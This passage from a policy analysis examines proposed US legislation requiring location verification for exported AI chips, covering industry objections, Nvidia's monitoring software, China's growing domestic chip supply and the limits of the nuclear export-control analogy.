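Senator Elizabeth Warren told the hearing that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to." The amendment would allow tagging but not require it, because Commerce could accept an inventory or an attestation instead. The department could also vary the method by region and company. A sensible rule would probably require pings in the places smugglers use most and accept attestations from large American cloud companies.

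Even if pings were used everywhere, the first requirement would cover only which country a chip is in, so a chip in Johor that served Alibaba would pass. The 2025 bill came a little closer to addressing this problem. Its reporting duty covered diversion to another user, and its study of workload verification might have led to checks on what tenants were doing.

### The promise of freer sales

Supporters also argue that verified chips would be easier to sell. Huizenga's first bill opened with a statement that security mechanisms could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. Both that bill and the June amendment have Commerce recommend ways to relax the rules for chips with these mechanisms, but neither relaxes any controls itself.

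Such a bargain has a precedent in Japan, where METI relaxed its rules on moving machine tools that had relocation detectors. A bargain for chips would help foreign buyers more now than when Huizenga introduced the bill, because since November 2026 a Malaysian or Singaporean data-centre company has needed a licence for every advanced chip. If the company could show each day that its chips had not moved, it would have a good argument for an exemption, though BIS would still want to know about its tenants.

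Companies that sell tracking technology also support the bill, and a mandate would bring them customers, which is a reason to check their accuracy claims. It is uncertain how much they would gain, because Commerce might choose audits instead, and Nvidia already gives away its monitoring software.

### Untested, or infeasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." That November, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. He said their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this." This comes from Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's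 Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review.

Foster's account is second-hand, and he wants the bill to pass. He said Nvidia never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. But his account fits the H100 demonstrations. It also fits Fleet Intelligence, the fleet-management service Nvidia announced in December 2025, although Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the service could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

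"Untested" is a fairer description of the bill's checks than the association's word, "infeasible". All three versions limit Commerce to techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law, and the two later ones allow audits, which companies have carried out for years. But nobody has published error rates for timing checks across thousands of real sites, and errors could produce more reports than BIS can handle. If a daily check wrongly failed one chip in a thousand, a million exported chips would produce a thousand false alarms a day. Letting owners retry before anyone has to report a failure would remove most of these, except where a whole site had a bad connection.

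The assessment in the June amendment partly addresses this objection, since Commerce would have to consult engineers and companies before writing the rule. But the amendment doesn't include a field trial, and 210 days would be a tight schedule for one. Rehman complains that the deadlines are already too long and assumes that industry pressure lengthened them. Commerce is free to finish early and could, for instance, start with a pilot in Singapore and Malaysia while it prepared the report.

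### Backdoors and kill switches

Nvidia has publicly objected on security grounds. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that Nvidia's chips do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to get in or take control). He did not object to optional software that the customer controls. He compared compulsory controls to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that gave officials a way to obtain the keys.

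The Clipper chip is a mixed precedent for location checks. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could bypass the part that gave the government access. His finding is better evidence that people can evade a mandated mechanism than that criminals will exploit one. A location ping also needs much less access than Clipper did, because it gives the landmark server no control over the chip and no view of the owner's data.

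Some critics also warn that the act would force companies to build remote shutdown into their chips. The June amendment largely addresses this concern. Under its final provisions, nothing in it directs Commerce to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, including kill switches and geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside an approved area. The locks on Japanese machine tools would fall into this category.

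Commerce could still decide to require a kill switch, because the amendment only withholds an instruction to do so and leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact. Commerce already attaches conditions to licences, as it did for the H200. To rule out compulsory kill switches, Congress would have to write that Commerce "may not" require them.

Security specialists also warn more broadly that any new mechanism can introduce new weaknesses, and this is harder to dismiss. Location software adds code to a chip's firmware and needs a network connection. An attacker who compromised the update system could reach many chips at once. The record of each chip's location and user would also be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

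The amendment requires Commerce to study such weaknesses before mandating the later, stronger mechanisms, and to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. For the first round, it provides only for consultation and "best practices". Commerce could avoid most of the technical risk by choosing audits, but it would then rely on the method that Company-1 allegedly defeated.

### China's questions about the H20

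China reacted to the idea before Congress had voted on it. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a weaker chip made for China. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and Reber's article followed within a week.

The regulator was responding to a bill that had no legal force at the time. Beijing also had a commercial reason to cast doubt on the H20, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In July 2026 it denounced the plan to put the three chip measures into the defence bill, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

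China's suspicion has some basis in the June amendment. The requirement covers listed chips sent to any foreign country, including those that Commerce licenses for China. An H200 sold lawfully to Tencent could therefore need a location-checking mechanism, and the United States would learn something about where the chip was. Commerce could use its power to vary the method by region and accept audits or attestations instead, but audits in China depend on the Chinese Ministry of Commerce, and few Chinese buyers could offer an attestation that Washington would accept.

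### Will buyers go elsewhere?

Opponents also fear that foreign customers will choose suppliers that don't track their products. On 17 November 2026, in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt urged colleagues not to harm the American AI chip industry through the defence bill.

Japan's experience with machine tools suggests when this is likely to happen. Exporters there complained that detectors made small lathes uncompetitive, and many companies make small lathes. A data centre that wants Blackwell chips has fewer alternatives, and smugglers' customers in China pay well above list price for Nvidia's products. A software location check should cost an honest buyer little by comparison. Distrust may be a bigger problem than cost, particularly for governments that want to run sensitive systems on the chips. That problem would grow if Huawei or another foreign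 maker could supply enough comparable chips.

The June amendment has Commerce compare foreign chips with American ones every year and allows a waiver, but the waiver would be difficult to use. Commerce would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that its other export-control powers have not dealt adequately with the supply of foreign chips outside the rule. A temporary fall in Nvidia's sales would not be enough. Commerce would also have to send Congress a detailed quantitative justification 30 days in advance.

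### Is Nvidia's own requirement enough?

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence software. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, the company presented this as a way to combat smuggling and diversion. Faisal adds that the software can track processors for US government audits. In its announcement, Nvidia said its wider compliance programme aimed to strengthen oversight of how its technology is "sold, deployed and accessed worldwide".

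This makes it harder for the industry to argue that monitoring is impractical. It could also cover the most suspicious large buyers sooner than a law would, since the law's final rule might not appear until the end of 2027.

A private requirement still leaves gaps that a law could close. Nvidia's announcement covers neoclouds, while much of the smuggling passes through small resellers and shell companies that don't run data centres. The announcement includes no commitment from other chip designers, and Nvidia could relax its terms if sales slowed. If a customer removes the software, Nvidia can stop supplying it, but breaking a contract with Nvidia is not in itself an export offence. Under the June amendment, breaking Commerce's rule would violate the 2018 export control law, which carries fines and prison terms.

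A law would also let Commerce decide when someone must report a missing chip. Nvidia may be reluctant to report a large customer because of a few slow replies. If Commerce leaves out the optional reporting duty, or accepts attestations from buyers it knows little about, the law could add less than Nvidia's contracts already do.

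## Where do nuclear goods and AI chips differ as things to control?

Many proposals for controlling AI chips, including registers, random inspections and unique serial numbers, come from nuclear practice. Whether they suit chips depends on the goods and the buyers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, while a single company carries out some of the steps in making an AI chip. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the market researcher IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026).

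| | Nuclear dual-use goods | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | 6 to 59 for each listed item | At least 13 designers, but one company for some production steps |
| Units sold | More than 1,000 MKS gauges to Iran in three years | 678,000 by Nvidia in China in six months |
| Number a buyer needs | Thousands of centrifuges, each with many kinds of part | 10,000 to 100,000 to train a leading model, a few to run it |
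| Loss of value | Slow; traders resold used centrifuges | Behind the leaders within a few years, but still usable |
| Use from abroad | No | Yes, by renting |
| Help from the maker | Often essential | Little, once the chips are running |
| Domestic substitutes | Iran learned to make rotors; Libya never had any for its advanced model | Chinese makers supply about half of China's market |
| Buyer's state | Iraq, Libya and Iran, all under sanctions at times | China, a major industrial power |

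### Few makers, many sellers

Comparing 59 manufacturers with one is a little misleading, because the 59 make finished goods, while the one handles a single step in production. IDC tracks 11 Chinese suppliers of AI chips. With Nvidia and AMD, at least 13 companies offer a finished product, which is within the range of manufacturer numbers for nuclear goods.

The supply of AI chips is concentrated further up the chain. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the key companies are in five places: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield thinks a register of advanced chips could begin with reports from only six companies, among them Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft.

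This gives the United States strong control over who can make advanced chips and who can buy them first. It has much less control over later sales, because the chips pass through hundreds of small resellers. A register that six companies filled in would record the sale to a distributor in Singapore, but not what the distributor's customer did with the chips.

AI chips are also easier to define than nuclear goods. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022, and less than 1% of the high-end ones. A threshold can therefore cover nearly all of these AI chips without restricting the chips in phones or cars. Most of the Iranian shipments that the UN Panel examined fell below the control lists' thresholds, whereas the known chip smugglers mostly moved goods that were plainly listed. Officials therefore need end-use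 rules for chips mainly to control who uses them, and much less to cover unlisted goods.

Sastry and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to training a model on many linked gaming chips, though it would be less efficient. If developers learned to do it well, regulators would find it as hard to set a threshold for chips as they do for valves.

### Ten thousand centrifuges and ten thousand chips

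Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges from the Khan network, and the lower of Barnett's two figures for a training cluster is also 10,000 chips. What share of the centrifuges or chips would authorities have to intercept to stop each project?

A centrifuge needs all its parts. Suppose each machine takes one each of 30 kinds of part, roughly the number of kinds in Matrix Churchill's order for Iraq. Libya's order then comes to 300,000 parts, and the number of machines it can build is the number it has of the scarcest part:

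$$\text{machines} = \min(p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_{30})$$

Chips are interchangeable, so a developer who loses some can train on the rest for longer. If the run would take $t_0$ days with every chip and authorities seize a share $s$ of them, it takes

$$t = \frac{t_0}{1-s}$$

The table assumes a 100-day training run. For centrifuges, it assumes that authorities seize only one kind of part and that Libya can't replace it.

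| Share seized of one part, or of the chips | Share of all centrifuge parts | Centrifuges Libya can still build | Length of the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 0.7% | about 7,800 | 128 days |
| 50% | 1.7% | 5,000 | 200 days |
| 90% | 3% | 1,000 | 1,000 days |
| 100% | 3.3% | 0 | never finishes |

The first row is the seizure at Taranto, where officials removed 2,208 casings. Roughly 1,000 machines of Libya's advanced model could have enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. Authorities therefore had to stop just over 90% of the units of one part, which was only about 3% of the whole order. The choice of part matters more than the number stopped, because casings were far easier to replace than rotors.

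No single component plays that role in a shipment of finished servers. Seizing 22% of the servers would delay the training run by four weeks, and the developer could probably make up the loss sooner. By IDC's count, Huawei ships about 3,200 AI chips a day in China. These chips are not equivalent to Nvidia's, and a developer can't easily mix the two in one training run, but it could move other work to Huawei's chips or rent chips abroad.

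A deadline makes the task somewhat easier. If the model would be worthless after a year, authorities would need to seize 73% of the chips to delay the run past that date. But developers keep finding ways to train with less computing power, while the work of enriching uranium for a bomb does not shrink in this way. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a developer that lost two-thirds of its chips could wait a year and then train the same model in the same time as before.

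Enforcement looks harder still across the whole trade. If smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, as CNAS estimated, enforcement would have had to stop 93% of them to leave fewer than 10,000, or about 29% to leave fewer than 100,000. The chips went to many customers, so a lower rate might have prevented any one of them from assembling a large cluster. Even so, interception alone seems more likely to delay Chinese developers than to stop them. A year's delay may still be valuable if the purpose is to keep a lead.

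Schemes that involve more chips are easier to detect. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report on security hardware for AI chips, calculates the chance of catching tampered chips if inspectors test one chip in a thousand at random. A batch of 1,000 tampered chips has a 63% chance of being caught. By the same formula, a batch of 10,000 would almost certainly be caught, while a batch of six would have a 0.6% chance. The method would also work for diverted chips, but only if inspectors had a register to draw the sample from and could demand to see any chip on it.

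Chip controls can do much less once a model exists. Barnett points out that a few chips can run a model that took thousands to train, and that the weights of the largest open models fit into about a terabyte. Sastry and colleagues find no close nuclear parallel to this. Khan's customers received centrifuge drawings and even bomb designs but still needed the plant and the uranium, whereas someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product.

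### Ageing, repairs and distance

Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because each generation is out of date within years or even months. A developer has to keep buying to stay competitive, so a supplier can harm it at any time by stopping sales. Suppliers of nuclear equipment don't have this leverage after a sale, because old equipment remains useful. Iran, for instance, was willing to buy used centrifuges from Khan's network.

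But old chips remain useful. The military-linked university in Xi'an was still renting servers with A100s in 2026, six years after Nvidia introduced the chip. Barnett worries that governments expecting a worldwide ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips beforehand. This fits with Belfield's point, because old chips lose value mainly when competitors can buy new ones. If such a ban stopped everyone from buying new chips, stockpiled H100s would keep their value much longer.

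A customer needs little from Nvidia once its servers are running. At the replacement rate in the Illinois study, a smuggled cluster of 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year, and the owner could replace them from a small stock of spares. If Nvidia refused repairs or software updates, it would inconvenience the owner but probably not shut the cluster down. Newer liquid-cooled racks may depend more on the manufacturer.

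Nuclear buyers often needed experts as well as parts, as Iraq needed Bruno Stemmler, and investigators could look for those experts. Smugglers of AI servers don't need any, because China already has many engineers who know how to use Nvidia's products.

AI chips can also be used from a distance. Iran had to get its gauges to Natanz, so a border check could in principle have stopped every one, but such a check can't stop someone from renting chips that stay abroad.

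### What China can make for itself

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company had about 95% of China's market before the export controls, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). In the first half of 2026 its share was 34%, and its shipments fell 44% from a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips, up from just over 300,000, and took 28% of the market. The Chinese makers T-Head (owned by Alibaba), Cambricon, Kunlunxin (Baidu) and Hygon together held another 19%. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers increased their shipments.

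Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company's Ascend chips had already outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huawei conceded that figures for Nvidia's share are hard to collect. Its claim puts Huawei in a stronger position than IDC's figures do, possibly because it counted a later period or different products.

The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) notes in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) that IDC does not say which products make up Nvidia's share, or whether it includes advanced chips such as the B200 and B300. Licensed H200s can't explain much of it, because China let in the first deliveries only in August. The rest must be older or weaker models, or chips that arrived without a licence. If IDC counted many of these unlicensed chips, smuggling accounts for some of Nvidia's reported share.

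Unit counts also don't show differences in quality. By July 2026 Chinese chips had passed half the market, but Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models, according to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026). Smugglers' prices also suggest a gap, since Chinese customers would be unlikely to pay well above list price for Nvidia's chips if Huawei's were as good and as plentiful. Huawei is trying to narrow the gap, and its stated goal is for Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

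Like China, Iran built what it could at home and bought the rest abroad. Export denials gave both countries a reason to develop their own industries. But China started with far more engineers, money and factories, and a huge civilian market to pay for the effort.

It is harder to tell how much of Huawei's growth the American controls caused. Huang blames them for the loss of a $50 billion market to Huawei. But Beijing also requires Chinese companies to get approval before importing Nvidia chips that Washington allows, according to *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of Reuters reporting. A government that restricts these imports to protect its own chipmakers would probably have supported them without the American controls, though perhaps less urgently.

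### A stronger buyer

Beijing's import rules also show how different China is from earlier targets of export controls. Iraq, Libya and Iran wanted the goods and had few ways to retaliate. China can refuse the goods, penalise companies that comply with American rules, and offer countries in South-East Asia trade and investment that they would be reluctant to lose.

Several of the nuclear outcomes depended on force or the threat of it. Inspectors could dismantle Iraq's programme because Iraq had lost a war. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in 2025. No government is likely to enforce chip controls against China in that way, so chips that cross the border undetected will probably not be seized or destroyed later.

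China also has little need for secrecy. Chinese universities have bought restricted chips through published tenders, which makes the trade easier to research than Iraq's was. But openness also spares buyers most of the problems of secrecy, which led to mistakes and delays in Iraq.

### Treaty law and American law

Nuclear export controls begin with Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids members to supply nuclear material, or equipment designed for processing it, to states without nuclear weapons unless the material is under IAEA safeguards. The treaty doesn't cover ordinary pumps and machine tools, which governments control under Resolution 1540 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's voluntary guidelines. China subscribes to those guidelines, so a Chinese official who stops a shipment of centrifuge parts is applying a policy that Beijing has accepted.

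No such treaty covers AI chips, and the controls on them rest mainly on US law that applies abroad. Belfield attributes the support of Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea to shared concern about China and to their alliances with the United States. International support is partial. Taiwan and Malaysia have added controls of their own, but Singapore says it has no legal duty to enforce American ones, and China opposes the controls.

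Singapore charged the three suspects in its AI chip case with fraud against a supplier, so a smuggler who told suppliers the truth might have committed no offence there. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's denial notices don't cover AI chips, so a licensing officer in another country may not hear that the United States has refused a buyer unless it publishes the name or passes it on.

American policy on chips has also been less stable than the nuclear suppliers' guidelines. For example, if Washington asks other governments to stop H200s from reaching China, they can reasonably ask why it was willing to sell China the same chips.

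The nuclear rules were weaker in practice than on paper. Malaysian law did not cover SCOPE's centrifuge parts, despite the treaty, and Russia and China rejected the renewed UN sanctions on Iran. A shared norm gave governments grounds to co-operate, but they still had to pass laws and be willing to use them.

### Are chip controls a non-proliferation regime?

Belfield calls the controls of October 2022 the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" for advanced chips. He proposes to turn them into a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Producer countries would first give each chip a unique identity and keep a register. They would then add random audits, and later security features inside the chips. Eventually they would supply large quantities of advanced chips only to states that an international AI agency had found to be following its safety rules.

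*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) similarly treats computing power as an input like enriched uranium and names the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a model. It argues that export controls have helped make catastrophes with weapons of mass destruction rare, and cites a correlation of over 95% between the computing power behind an AI model and its benchmark scores.

The concentration of chip production and the ease of defining the goods both support these arguments. The correlation is weaker support, because little can be inferred from it about how long a given threshold will last. If the computing power needed for the same result falls by a factor of three or more each year, a limit that stops a dangerous model now may not stop one three years later. It is also hard to credit export controls alone for the rarity of nuclear weapons. Iraq, Libya and Iran obtained much of what they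 wanted, and war, inspections and diplomacy did much to change the outcome.

Later evidence has weakened two of Belfield's judgements from 2024. He wrote that smuggling was relatively small by most assessments, and that a Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away. Later estimates of smuggling run to hundreds of thousands of chips, and Chinese makers now supply about half their home market. He may still be right about the supply chain for the most advanced chips.

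*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology, much of it is software, private companies lead its development, and governments disagree about its dangers. Sastry and colleagues favour the comparison with uranium, but note that chips are harder to detect at ports because they are not radioactive.

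Some of these objections apply to uranium and bombs but not to the goods that suppliers struggled to control. Valves, pressure gauges and machine tools are general-purpose products made by private companies, and none is radioactive. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing. Centrifuge parts are therefore a better comparison than uranium for drawing lessons about chip smuggling.

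The objection about general purposes still applies in another form, because a forbidden use of an AI chip can look identical to a permitted one. An inspector who finds a pressure gauge at Natanz knows that something is wrong, but one who finds an H100 training a language model sees it doing what Nvidia sold it to do. The American data-centre rule therefore depends largely on where the customer has its headquarters, which makes it much closer to a control on a country's companies than on a purpose.

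The political objection is the hardest to answer. Hatz summarises an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from limiting the spread of weapons. In 1946 the Soviet Union had rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, which it saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China's position on chips is much like the Soviet one, because the controls exist chiefly to keep it behind. Belfield replies that his agreement would at least offer excluded countries a way in, which the present controls do not. But he expects the agency that judges compliance to consist of American allies, without China.

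In legal form, the chip controls therefore look more like the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc, which Belfield lists among the precedents. Western governments ran the embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Members needed one another's consent but not that of the Soviet bloc, which had a strong incentive to build its own industry.

Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful without being close, because researchers can also learn from nuclear methods that would fail for AI. Verification is one example. The IAEA can measure uranium and compare it with a declared inventory. Ansari points out that the chip controls depend on officials being able to confirm who uses a chip, detect its diversion and block access through the cloud, but provide no means of doing any of these. Ansari also cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to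 four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If Chinese makers keep growing at their present rate, a large share of the world's AI chips may by then come from companies that have no reason to install meters.
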